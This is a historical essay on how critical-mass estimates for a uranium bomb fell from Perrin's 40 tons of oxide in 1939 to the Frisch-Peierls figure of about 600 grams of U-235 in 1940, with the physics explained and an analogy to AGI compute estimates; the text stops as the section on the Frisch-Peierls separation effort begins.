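# Critical mass estimates for a uranium bomb, from tons to kilograms, and what they suggest about the compute AGI needs

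## What a critical mass is and what sets its size

The critical mass of a material is the smallest amount of it, in a given shape, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 40 metric tons for uranium. Reed (2004), in *A reader Inquires*, found no earlier use of the term "critical mass" and notes that Perrin was considering uranium oxide with slowed neutrons. Ten months later the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, a secret paper by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), gave about 600 grams for pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. The modern value for pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, according to Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. So the estimate fell from tons to grams mainly because the material changed, and it later rose to 46 kilograms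 because an error was corrected.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do about the full range of human cognitive work. People who estimate how much computation it would need face a similar question of whether one calculation could lower their estimate by several factors of ten. Whether the uranium case helps answer it depends on what changed in 1940, and explaining that change takes some physics.

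Both uranium-235 figures are for a bare sphere, a ball of metal with nothing around it. Adding a layer of other material, called a reflector or tamper, lowers the critical mass by sending some escaping neutrons back. According to Chadwick, this typically lowers it to a little less than half of the bare value.

### Fission and the two isotopes

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two pieces of comparable size, which can happen when a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts (MeV), while a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per atom. If every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the energy released would equal that of about 20,000 short tons of TNT. This figure comes from the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth Report, the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb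 project.

A fission also releases new neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. The average number per fission, written ν, is about 2.6 for uranium-235 and fast neutrons. For the reaction to hold steady, an average of one of these must split another nucleus, so the other 1.6 can be lost without stopping the chain.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, U-238 (99.3%) and U-235 (0.7%), which are forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons in their nuclei. They are chemically identical but respond very differently to neutrons. In *Mechanism of fission*, Wheeler (1967) recalls how Niels Bohr realised at Princeton in early 1939 that U-235 alone accounted for the fission experimenters had observed. John Dunning at Columbia University confirmed this for slow neutrons in 1940, using a sample that Alfred Nier had separated in Minnesota.

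### Cross sections and mean free paths

The chance that a neutron causes a given reaction in a nucleus depends on the nucleus's cross section for that reaction, which is its effective target area. Cross sections are measured in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Two physicists at Purdue University chose the name in 1942 because that area is large for a nuclear process.

Cross sections depend strongly on how fast the neutron moves. Fast neutrons still have about the energy they had when fission released them, 2 MeV on average. Slow neutrons have lost nearly all of that energy in collisions with light atoms. In the modern data that Chadwick uses, the fission cross section of U-235 is 587 barns for a slow neutron and about 1.2 barns for a fast one. This ratio of nearly 500 to 1 explains why slow neutrons attracted so much early attention.

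The cross section and the density of nuclei determine the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels between collisions of a given kind. If a cubic centimetre holds n nuclei, each with cross section σ, the mean free path is 1/(nσ), so doubling either n or σ halves it. In U-235 metal, a fast neutron travels about 17 centimetres on average before it causes a fission, but only about 4 centimetres before a collision that changes its direction appreciably (the transport mean free path).

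These distances are large for a 46-kilogram ball, whose radius is about 8.3 centimetres. A neutron flying straight out from the centre would travel only half the average distance to a fission before reaching the surface. Scattering repeatedly changes its direction, so it travels farther inside the metal and is more likely to split a nucleus before it escapes.

### Why natural uranium does not explode

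U-238 nuclei split only when the neutron is energetic enough. Their fission cross section falls from about 0.5 barns at 2 MeV to 0.014 barns at 1 MeV and 0.001 barns at 0.6 MeV. A newly released neutron therefore has some chance of splitting U-238, but soon loses it. According to a physics textbook from Macmillan Learning, neutrons at 1 to 2 MeV lose energy rapidly by inelastic scattering from U-238, in which part of the neutron's energy stays inside the nucleus. Below about 1 MeV, only U-235 can keep the chain reaction going, and only roughly one in every 140 nuclei in the metal is U-235. The neutron keeps losing energy until it reaches a few electronvolts, where U-238 absorbs neutrons strongly without splitting.

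A block of pure natural uranium has no critical mass, however large it is. Enlarging the block reduces only the share of neutrons that escape. The Nuclear Weapon Archive chapter explains that absorption, like fission, happens throughout the volume, so the balance between the two stays the same at any size.

One way round this is to mix the uranium with a moderator, a light material such as water or graphite whose atoms slow neutrons in relatively few collisions. Many neutrons then get past the energies at which U-238 absorbs them and reach the low energies at which U-235 has a very large cross section. Frisch and Peierls thought it "fairly certain" that natural uranium mixed with water would still not sustain a chain reaction. Graphite can work, as Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in December 1942.

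The memorandum was right, however, that a reaction of this kind makes a poor bomb. A neutron takes about 10⁻⁵ seconds to slow down and then, on average, about 10⁻⁴ seconds to hit a uranium nucleus, so the number of neutrons takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Once the temperature reaches several thousand degrees, the container breaks, and within another 10⁻⁴ seconds the uranium expands so far that the neutrons escape and the reaction stops. The reaction can grow only about threefold in that time, so it releases a few times the energy needed to break the container, which is no more than an ordinary high explosive delivers.

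The other way is isotope separation, any process that raises the share of U-235 above its natural 0.7%. With most of the U-238 gone, fast neutrons can sustain the chain reaction, so no time is spent slowing them down. Frisch and Peierls estimated that the number of neutrons would then grow by a factor of e every four billionths of a second. About eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram, which would take less than a microsecond at that rate.

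### How the critical mass scales

In a ball of U-235 with radius R, fission produces neutrons throughout the volume, which grows as R³, and neutrons escape through the surface, which grows as R². As the ball gets bigger, production therefore grows faster than loss. The critical radius is the radius at which the two are equal.

What fixes that radius in centimetres is the mean free path. A neutron's fate depends on how many mean free paths of metal lie between it and the surface, and the number of centimetres has no separate importance. If every mean free path doubled and the radius doubled too, each neutron would have the same history on a larger scale. So the critical radius is a fixed multiple k of the mean free path for fission:

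R = k/(nσ)

Here σ is the fission cross section. The multiple k depends on how common scattering is relative to fission and on ν, because with more neutrons per fission the ball can lose more of them and still sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls found that k was 0.8 with 2.3 neutrons per fission and no appreciable scattering. The real metal has a somewhat higher ν and frequent scattering, and its k is about 0.5 (8.3 centimetres divided by 17).

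The mass is the volume times the density ρ. The number of nuclei per unit volume, n, is ρ divided by the mass m of one nucleus. Putting these together gives

M = (4π/3)R³ρ = (4π/3) k³m³/(ρ²σ³)

The critical mass is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the density and the cube of the cross section. Suppose all the cross sections are half of what people had assumed, with density and ν unchanged. The ratio of scattering to fission stays the same, and so does k. Each mean free path doubles, so the critical radius doubles and the mass goes up eightfold. A physicist who knew the cross sections only to within a factor of two either way could put the critical mass anywhere from an eighth of the central estimate to eight times it, a 64-fold range.

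In practice the errors do not keep in proportion, and for that case a formula for k is useful. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed, worked from 1943 with an expression that Chadwick reproduces:

R = (π/√3) · √(λλt/(ν − 1)) ÷ [1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ/σt]

In the formula, λ is the mean free path for fission, λt is the transport mean free path, and σt is the cross section corresponding to λt. The formula is built around the geometric mean of the two distances, so the critical radius grows if neutrons travel farther before causing fission or before being turned back. The divisor corrects for the ball being only a few mean free paths across. With modern data, halving the fission cross section while keeping σt fixed raises the mass a little more than fourfold. Lowering ν by a tenth raises the mass by about half, because only the surplus over one neutron per fission counts.

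The formula itself was good. Chadwick put modern data into it and got 55 kilograms, against 46 from a full computer simulation, an error of roughly 20%. (He also quotes a critical radius of 8.8 centimetres for the 46-kilogram sphere. That radius fits the formula's 55 kilograms; at a density of 18.9 grams per cubic centimetre, 46 kilograms makes a ball of 8.3.)

Even the earliest detailed theory was nearly as good. Peierls published it in October 1939 but didn't apply it to any material, because he lacked reliable cross sections and neutron numbers. He combined ν and the ratio of scattering to fission into a single parameter between 0 and 1, and gave an approximate formula for each end of the scale. U-235 falls in the middle, at about 0.51, where neither formula strictly applies. But Reed found in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* that, with modern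 data, the average of the two overstates the critical mass by only about 14% compared with diffusion theory. Diffusion theory, the standard method, treats the neutrons as a gas spreading through the metal, and gives a radius of 8.26 centimetres and a mass of about 45 kilograms.

The inputs to the formula were poorly known. Chadwick estimates that when Los Alamos opened in 1943, the fission cross section was uncertain by more than 25 to 50%, ν by 15% or more and the transport cross section by about 20%. He carried those uncertainties through the formula and found that the critical mass, then estimated at 60 kilograms, could have been as low as 27 or as high as 270. The answer could vary by a factor of ten even though no input was off by anything close to that. The range extends much further above 60 kilograms than below it because the formula divides by the cube of a small number, which stretches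 the upper end. An estimator who assumed equal margins on both sides of 60 kilograms would have missed most of the range above it.

### Mass, effort and cost

A critical mass is an amount of material, and it doesn't by itself determine how hard a bomb is to build. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive chapter, American physicists in the summer of 1940 commonly put the critical size of a U-235 bomb at one to a hundred kilograms. They were almost certain that a slow-neutron reaction in unseparated uranium would take tons of metal and tons of moderator. U-235 therefore required far less material, but each kilogram of it had to be extracted from at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium, so 46 kilograms would take more than six tons even with no waste. The isotopes differ in mass by little more than 1%, and chemical methods cannot separate them. In 1940 the only isotopes anyone had separated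 on a large scale were those of hydrogen, one of which is twice as heavy as the other.

The effort needed per kilogram is therefore a separate quantity with its own uncertainties, and nuclear cross sections don't help estimate it. It depends on the route, meaning the specified way of building the device. Using natural uranium with a moderator takes a great deal of material that must be purified but not separated, while the U-235 route takes little material but an extraordinary amount of work on every gram.

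Total cost depends on the critical mass, the effort per kilogram, and how fast a government wants the result. According to the Smyth Report, authorities in 1940 thought that a year and $100,000 would show whether a graphite and uranium reactor could work, but could say only that the ultimate objective might take years and millions of dollars. A better cross-section measurement changes the estimated mass without changing the effort per kilogram, while a better separation process changes only the effort. A thousandfold fall in the mass therefore cuts the cost a thousandfold only if the effort per kilogram stays the same, and pure U-235 took far more effort per kilogram to produce than uranium oxide.

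## 1939: estimates in tons, and a nation turned into a factory

On 6 January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiment that revealed fission. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. The historian Stuewer recounts that Niels Bohr carried the news across the Atlantic on his way to spend a semester at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. By the end of the month physicists in New York, Washington and Baltimore had confirmed the result.

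Nobody doubted that fission released energy, but physicists did not know whether each fission released enough neutrons to cause another, and their first guesses differed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of opinion during that year, reports that Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested a chain reaction to Frisch. Frisch concluded that there must be too few neutrons, because otherwise uranium deposits would have sustained a chain reaction long ago and would no longer exist. Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley guessed the opposite. In a letter of 5 February, he wrote that he thought a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen, "might very well blow itself to hell". Such a cube weighs about 11 kilograms.

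Frisch's argument is reasonable for natural uranium, but it doesn't apply to pure U-235, which isn't found in nature. Frisch considered pure U-235 a year later.

### Perrin's 40 tons of oxide

The first published estimate came from Paris. At the Collège de France, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski reported on 18 March that fission releases neutrons, and on 22 April that it releases an average of 3.5, give or take 0.7. Later experiments showed that 3.5 was too high. None of the three was a theorist, according to Delime's 2022 doctoral thesis on the French physicists, *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*. They had trouble turning their measurements into a model, so Joliot brought in Francis Perrin, who had doctorates in mathematics and physics. Perrin saw all the group's documents from March onwards.

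Perrin wanted to know how much uranium oxide a chain reaction would need. A neutron in a ball of oxide can split a nucleus, disappear into one without splitting it, or escape through the surface. At the critical radius, the new neutrons from fission exactly replace those that absorption and escape remove. Diffusion theory reduces this balance to one quantity, the surplus s. It is the average number of new neutrons for each neutron absorbed, minus one. The critical radius is then

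R = (π/√3) · √(λaλt/s)

Here λa is the average distance a neutron travels before it is absorbed, and λt is the transport mean free path. The expression matches the first part of the later Los Alamos formula, except that it includes every kind of absorption, not only fission.

The surplus, s, is a small difference between two larger numbers, so the estimated critical mass is very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that one absorbed neutron in three causes a fission. With 3.5 neutrons per fission, the surplus is about 0.17. With 4.2, the top of the French error margin, it is 0.4, and the critical mass falls to about a quarter of its previous value, because the mass varies as 1/s^(3/2). With 2.8, the bottom of the margin, each absorbed neutron yields only 0.93 new ones, so the surplus is negative and no amount of oxide can sustain a chain reaction. The measurement that made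 a chain reaction look possible was therefore consistent with a modest critical mass, a huge one or none at all.

In April Perrin put the critical mass of uranium oxide above 15 tons. His paper in the *Comptes Rendus* of 1 May gave 40 metric tons, which Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, calls the first published numerical estimate for a uranium compound. At the density of solid oxide, roughly 8.3 grams per cubic centimetre, 40 tons make a ball about 2.1 metres across. Adding a tamper around the oxide lowered Perrin's figure to 12 tons and reduced the radius by about a third.

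*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), which compares the calculations of the period, finds Perrin's method correct but his treatment of the tamper less than optimal. His inputs are harder to assess. He had the Paris group's neutron measurement, but Reed gives only a "likely provenance" for the values Perrin used. Reed's accounts also differ on the neutrons involved. His 2004 note describes them as slowed, while his later study of Perrin calls the 40 tons a fast-neutron estimate.

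If Perrin's number is read as an estimate for fast neutrons, it does not mark a real threshold. A block of natural uranium has no critical mass, for the reasons given above, and the oxygen in the oxide does not change that. If it is read as an estimate for slow neutrons, the answer depends on what slows them, and Frisch and Peierls later thought that water would not work. Perrin got a finite mass because his inputs gave a neutron surplus, and his method could not have shown him that those inputs were wrong.

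The Paris group nonetheless used his tonnages to decide how much material to buy. On 13 May Joliot agreed terms with the Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo: five tons of natural uranium oxide for a first trial, then fifty more if the trial succeeded. The parties never signed the full contract. The group was also thinking about a bomb. In the first days of May it had filed three patents, two on producing and controlling energy and one on explosive charges.

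### How the figure became one for U-235

Perrin's estimates were for uranium oxide with the natural mix of isotopes, but a common retelling applies them to uranium-235. Ord (2022) makes this error in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, giving the estimates as 44 tons for a bare sphere and 13 tons with a neutron reflector. These figures are evidently Perrin's 40 and 12 metric tons converted to American short tons.

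Uranium makes up about 85% of the oxide's weight and U-235 makes up 0.7% of the uranium, so Perrin's 40 tons of oxide contained only about 240 kilograms of U-235. That figure isn't an estimate of the critical mass of pure U-235, because the pure metal has no U-238 to absorb neutrons and its nuclei sit much closer together.

Ord compares the 44 tons with the "pound or two" that Frisch and Peierls found in early 1940, and labels both as U-235. The two figures are not for the same material, and there was no earlier published figure for Frisch and Peierls to correct. The ratio between them, more than 60,000, is therefore not the size of an error, and it doesn't show how far a technical estimate can drop when someone does the calculation properly.

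Ord's mistake may have been easy to make because some physicists did think the critical mass of U-235 was measured in tons. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) refers to an old value of "several tons" for U-235, which physicists had discussed before the war based on simple random-walk theories, in which a neutron moves at random from one collision to the next. A remark at a meeting in Washington in April 1939, described below, is consistent with this. Physicists may well have mentioned such a value in conversation, but Perrin's paper is not evidence that they did.

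### Flügge's explosion and Peierls's formula

In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, asked in *Die Naturwissenschaften* whether nuclear energy had practical uses. His article reviewed research from around the world. He also calculated that in a large enough mass, all the available uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. He expected "an exceedingly violent explosion", in the translation used by Badash and colleagues.

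On that assumption, splitting every uranium nucleus in a cubic metre of solid uranium oxide would release as much energy as roughly 140 million tons of TNT. That volume contains about seven tons of uranium, and each fission releases 200 MeV.

The weak point in Flügge's estimate is the assumption that everything reacts before the block flies apart. In a slow-neutron reaction, each growth by a factor of e takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second. Going from one fission to all the nuclei in a cubic metre of oxide takes about 65 such steps, or more than six thousandths of a second, and the material would have expanded and stopped the reaction long before then. Fast neutrons would make the growth quicker, but they can't sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. So although Flügge was right about how much energy the block contains, neither slow nor fast neutrons could release it in an explosion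 as he assumed. He also didn't supply a usable critical radius. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* describes his approach as a "ponderous alternative" to calculating one.

Rudolf Peierls, at the University of Birmingham, set out to improve on Perrin's method. The *Proceedings of the Cambridge Philosophical Society* received his paper on 14 June and published it in October. Diffusion theory is strictly valid only for a ball many mean free paths across, and Peierls wanted a treatment that covered small balls too. In modern notation, the single parameter ξ with which he described the material satisfies

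ξ² = (ν − 1)σf/(σs + νσf)

where σf and σs are the cross sections for fission and scattering. If ν is barely above 1, ξ is close to 0. Neutrons then scarcely replace themselves, the ball has to be large, and they diffuse through it as a gas would. If ν is very large, ξ is close to 1, so a small ball is enough even though most neutrons leave it after few collisions or none. These are the two limiting cases for which Peierls gave formulas.

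Historians of the physics disagree about how good the result was. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* concludes that Peierls did worse than Perrin, while Reed calls Peierls's model accurate and quite general. Reed's numbers help explain how both views are possible. For U-235 with modern data, the formula for small ξ gives a critical mass about 15% below the diffusion-theory value, and the formula for large ξ gives one about 50% above it. That is a step back from the standard method for a theorist concerned with the mathematics, but an error of 50% would hardly have mattered to someone deciding whether a bomb was feasible in 1939, when nobody knew whether the critical mass was in kilograms or tons. Chadwick treats Peierls's paper as the start of the line of simple formulas that physicists later used for fast critical masses.

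Yet Peierls put no numbers into his formulas. He lacked reliable inputs, and Reed points out that experimenters had then observed fission only with slow neutrons. He also had little reason to look for the numbers. Thirty years later, he told an interviewer that he had hesitated to publish because he did not want to draw attention to "something as delicate as that". He went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely, and that a bomb would need tangible quantities of separated U-235, which he thought no one was likely to produce. According to Reed, Peierls apparently did not consider a fast-neutron bomb of pure U-235 until Frisch approached him about it in early 1940.

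So by October 1939, a physicist in any country could read, in a public journal, a formula good enough to show that a bomb would need only kilograms of U-235. The formula required values for properties of U-235 that were still unknown, because nobody had yet separated a usable amount of it. A theorist could have guessed those values, but only if he thought the calculation was worth doing.

### Bohr's two arguments

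Bohr gave physicists two separate reasons to doubt that a bomb was near, and later accounts often run them together.

In a short paper of 15 February 1939, Bohr proposed that the fission experimenters saw with slow neutrons came from U-235 alone. Only a month earlier, Alfred Nier had published an accurate measurement of how rare that isotope is. If Bohr was right, no quantity of natural uranium would make a bomb, because a chain reaction in it would need slowed neutrons and would develop too slowly for a violent explosion.

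The argument was correct, but it was not accepted right away. Experiments with Nier's separated samples proved it only in March 1940, and in the meantime others kept writing about explosions in ordinary uranium. Flügge did so in June 1939. A month earlier, in *Nuclear Physics*, Adler and von Halban (1939) had warned that a system with a high concentration of uranium might explode once the chain reaction had started. They proposed controlling it with cadmium, which strongly absorbs neutrons.

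Bohr accepted that pure U-235 might well explode, but argued that industry could not be expected to separate enough of it. He made this argument to a group at Princeton that included George Placzek, Eugene Wigner, Leon Rosenfeld and John Wheeler, in a conversation that Badash and colleagues date to 16 April 1939.

Bohr sounded quite different at the American Physical Society meeting in Washington at the end of that month. Newspapers reported him insisting that a chain reaction in pure U-235 was theoretically possible and could destroy a laboratory and its neighbourhood for many miles around. If a separation process suggested by Lars Onsager of Yale worked well, there might be enough U-235 to wreck New York City. This was consistent with what Bohr had said at Princeton, where he was judging whether anyone could obtain the material, not what would happen if someone did. But the separation argument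 was clearly weaker than the isotope argument, because a better separation process could make a U-235 bomb possible, whereas nuclear physics rules out a bomb of natural uranium.

Bohr's 1939 argument about separation also lacked reliable figures for the critical mass and for the effort needed to separate each kilogram of U-235. He based it on the general difficulty of separating isotopes of a heavy element and on some unstated idea of how much U-235 a bomb would need.

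### Where the factory remark comes from

In the best-known version, Bohr said that it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". Ord quotes this as a famous remark of 1939 but gives no source for it. He cites Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the bomb only for a later story, in which Bohr saw the scale of the Manhattan Project and joked that he had been right.

Badash and colleagues give another wording, which doesn't mention a factory: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Their source is the 1967 article in which Wheeler also recalls Bohr's insight about U-235. Wheeler was in the room, but he was writing 28 years later, when everyone knew how large the Manhattan Project had been, and he could easily have remembered the remark as more accurate than it was. The evidence that Badash and colleagues document goes back to this one witness,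 who changed the date of the conversation to 16 March in a later account.

The gist of the remark is better supported than its wording. In a 1944 memorandum that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Bohr recalled that before the war it had been "by no means certain whether the task would surpass human resources". He wrote that the progress he found when he reached England in October 1943 was a revelation to him. In lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed, Oppenheimer said that Bohr, when he left for Denmark in 1939, did not expect an explosive use of fission soon.

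In both sources, Bohr thought a bomb was remote because the task was so large. In neither does he say "never", and in the memorandum he is uncertain. The safest reading is that Bohr told colleagues in the spring of 1939 that separating enough U-235 would take something like a nation's whole effort, and that he saw this as a reason not to expect a bomb. The image of the United States as "one huge factory" sums up that view well, but historians should not treat it as a quotation from 1939.

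### Bombs for boats, and reassurance

In 1939, people who took the idea of a uranium bomb seriously expected it to be very heavy. On 31 March Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working at Columbia University, wrote to Victor Weisskopf that a "fast neutron bomb" would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane. He added that a boat could probably carry it easily and that its destructive power would go "beyond imagination".

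Szilard used the same image in the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August for President Roosevelt. He wrote that a single bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the whole port and some of the country around it, but that such bombs might prove too heavy to carry by air. Szilard had thought of the boat a month before Perrin published his figure of 40 tons, so the idea did not come from that figure, which agreed with what was already expected. Szilard's phrase also shows that the idea of using fast neutrons was available a year before Frisch and Peierls, but he had no estimate of how much of a particular material a bomb would need.

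The letter asked only for a liaison between the government and the physicists, help in securing uranium ore, and perhaps help in finding private money. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it on 11 October. Ten days later a new Advisory Committee on Uranium met under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It recommended buying four tons of graphite and, if early results were satisfactory, fifty tons of uranium oxide, the same amount Joliot had arranged to buy in May. The military provided $6,000 in early 1940. The American and French plans both concerned natural uranium in bulk, which suited a reactor but not a bomb.

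Enrico Fermi described the Columbia experiments to American naval and army officers in March. The Navy was more interested in a power source than an explosive, because an engine that needed no oxygen could keep a submarine under water indefinitely. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College gave a power source even odds and thought an explosive far less likely, but he still persuaded the government to look into Belgian stocks of uranium. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made. Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had his friend Winston Churchill write to the Secretary of State for Air to the same effect in August. By the autumn Britain had nearly abandoned its uranium research, despite some more hopeful analyses by James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron.

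In early May William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of U-235 would blow a hole in the earth a hundred miles across, a week after the physicists in Washington had given far more cautious estimates. C. P. Snow, editor of the British magazine *Discovery*, wrote in September that it would be difficult to exaggerate the power of such a weapon, and that if physics allowed a bomb, some laboratory would make one. Popular articles could claim far more than physicists had calculated because there was no published mass to check them against.

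Other articles were reassuring, such as "Don't Worry, It Can't Happen" (Harrington, 1940), written by a *Scientific American* staff writer for the magazine. According to readers' annotations on the Fermat's Library website, the title was based on an experiment by Joliot's group in France. The group had put uranium oxide in ordinary water and found that the neutrons failed to multiply, so a chain reaction would die out. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, and the group had limited its conclusion to the conditions of the test.

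The reassurance was justified for uranium oxide in ordinary water, and it agrees with what Frisch and Peierls wrote in their secret memorandum of March 1940. But the experiment tested only one arrangement of one material, so it could not settle whether a bomb was possible. Frisch's early argument from the ore deposits and Bohr's isotope argument have the same limit. Each gives a good reason why a certain form of uranium will not explode, but none applies to pure U-235.

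### The number nobody had published

Perrin's estimate of 40 tons was for natural uranium oxide. Bohr's remark about a nation's efforts was about separating U-235, and he gave no figures. Nobody could judge whether a U-235 bomb was practical without calculating how much U-235 it needed, and no such calculation was in print at the end of 1939.

The closest thing to a public figure came from the Washington meeting in April, where Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a mass of U-235 a yard in diameter would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", though he thought this very unlikely to happen. A ball of uranium metal that size weighs about 7.5 tons. Furry was describing an explosion for a newspaper audience, and nothing suggests that he had calculated the smallest amount that would work. But his figure suggests how large a device a physicist might then have imagined, and it fits the later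 recollection of "several tons".

Bohr's separation argument looks stronger at that scale. Producing 7.5 tons of U-235 would require processing more than a thousand tons of natural uranium, even with no waste. At the modern critical mass of 46 kilograms, the total effort would be about 160 times smaller, assuming the same effort per kilogram. Someone who had the larger mass in mind could have judged the difficulty of separation correctly and still called the project preposterous.

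The gap lasted partly because each missing piece of knowledge gave people less reason to look for the next. Physicists had not measured the fast-neutron cross section of U-235 because nobody had a large enough sample. Nobody was trying to produce large samples for a weapon because separation on that scale seemed hopeless. It seemed hopeless partly because nobody knew how much U-235 a bomb required, and people assumed it was a large amount. Peierls had the formula but set it aside for the reasons already given.

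In early 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone gave him a quantity of pure U-235. Reed takes this question from Peierls's memoirs. With the separation assumed to be done, they had only the critical mass to work out.

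## 1940: the Frisch–Peierls calculation

Frisch put his question to Peierls at the University of Birmingham around February 1940, according to Reed (2025) in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Reed describes Frisch as a master builder of instruments and Peierls as an outstanding theorist. Marcus Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, had recruited Peierls in 1937 and offered Frisch a lectureship in the summer of 1939. The British authorities classed both men as enemy aliens. According to Mark Chadwick (not James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron), the authorities let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar.

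Frisch had recently used Bohr's reasoning to dismiss the idea of a violent chain reaction, in a review of nuclear physics for the Chemical Society. At worst, he thought, the uranium would go off like a pile of gunpowder. Early in 1940 he went over this argument again and noticed that it did not cover pure U-235. Most physicists thought nobody would ever have that material in quantity, but Frisch had been studying ways to separate isotopes and had come to think that one method might work for uranium. He therefore had a practical reason to ask what pure U-235 would do.

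### The case left out

Two isotopes and two kinds of neutron, fast and slow, give four possible chain reactions. Physicists already had reasons to rule out three of them as explosives, which left fast neutrons in pure U-235. Frisch and Peierls wrote in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that the use of nearly pure U-235 in a bomb "apparently has not so far been seriously considered".

Other physicists had come close to this calculation. Bohr had said in April 1939 that pure U-235 might explode, and Szilard had written of a "fast neutron bomb" a few weeks earlier. In a secret report to German Army Ordnance, dated 6 December 1939, Werner Heisenberg stated that an explosive reaction could occur only in almost pure U-235. He added that enriching uranium was the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than existing ones. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives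 That Heisenberg Did not Present*, found that the equations in his report deal with reactors. Heisenberg derived no critical mass for an explosive, although Meyer and Schwarz think he could easily have obtained a crude one from the report's contents.

So the idea that pure U-235 might explode was at least ten months old by February 1940. Frisch added the question of how much U-235 an explosion would require.

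Peierls may have seen part of this already. Chadwick credits him with realising in 1939 that a fast-neutron chain reaction was possible in U-235. But if Peierls's later recollection is correct, he stopped before considering how much would be needed, because U-235 was so hard to separate. Frisch put that difficulty aside for the moment by asking about U-235 that had already been separated.

### The mass

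The calculation has four inputs:

- The metal has a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre.
- The fission cross section of U-235 for fast neutrons is 10 barns, or 10⁻²³ square centimetres.
- Each fission releases 2.3 neutrons.
- Scattering is negligible, so a neutron that hits a nucleus splits it.

Frisch and Peierls took the 2.3 from two independent measurements. The cross section and the absence of scattering were assumptions.

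The first step is to count the nuclei in a cubic centimetre. An amount of U-235 weighing 235 grams contains 6.02 × 10²³ atoms (Avogadro's number), so 15 grams contain

n = 15 × 6.02 × 10²³ / 235 = 3.84 × 10²²

The mean free path is 1 divided by n times the cross section:

λ = 1 / (3.84 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) = 1 / 0.384 = 2.6 centimetres

With scattering left out, this is both the distance to the next collision and the distance to the next fission. Frisch and Peierls put the critical radius at 0.8 times the mean free path:

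R = 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.1 centimetres

A sphere of that radius, about the size of a golf ball, has a volume of (4π/3) × 2.1³, or 38.8 cubic centimetres. At 15 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs 582 grams, which Frisch and Peierls rounded to 600. In their shorter, non-technical paper for officials, they gave the figure as "about one pound", which is 454 grams.

Frisch and Peierls stated the factor of 0.8 without deriving it, so historians have had to reconstruct its origin. The obvious source is the formula Peierls published in October 1939. Without scattering, his parameter ξ depends only on the number of neutrons per fission and equals √(1.3/2.3), or 0.75. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius*, a 2026 paper from the University of Houston, finds that the 0.8 then follows directly from Peierls's approximate solution. An earlier paper from the same department, *Predictions of critical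 radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45*, obtains the 2.1 cm radius from Peierls's model and graph.

The choice of formula made some difference. Chadwick got 440 grams when he put the 1940 inputs into the formula that Los Alamos used from 1943. With the same inputs, the diffusion formula that Perrin had used for uranium oxide gives a radius of 4.1 centimetres and a mass of about 4.4 kilograms. That is too high, because diffusion theory does not suit so small a ball, but even this answer, seven times larger than 600 grams, is only a few kilograms.

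Frisch and Peierls, who were thinking of sintered (pressed and heated from powder) or hammered metal, assumed too low a density. Solid uranium has a density of about 18.9 grams per cubic centimetre, and because critical mass varies as the inverse square of density, using that value would have lowered their estimate to below 400 grams. Their cautious density therefore raised the estimate, but by far too little to offset the effect of their optimistic cross section.

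Frisch and Peierls also used the mean free path to calculate their growth time of four billionths of a second. A fission neutron travels at about 10⁹ centimetres a second, so it covers the mean free path of 2.6 centimetres in 2.6 billionths of a second. They assumed that two neutrons then replace it.

In the paper for officials, Frisch and Peierls wrote that they were "fairly confident" of a critical size of roughly a pound, but that the figure relied on theoretical ideas that nobody had confirmed. They proposed to settle it by separating a small amount of U-235 and measuring its properties. They gave no range, though they could have calculated one from their formula, in which the mass varies as the inverse cube of the cross section. A cross section of 5 barns gives nearly 5 kilograms, and 2 barns gives 75 kilograms.

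### The effort

A correct critical mass alone could not resolve Bohr's doubt about separation, and no laboratory in early 1940 had separated even one gram of U-235. Frisch and Peierls therefore also estimated the equipment needed to produce U-235 at a useful rate.

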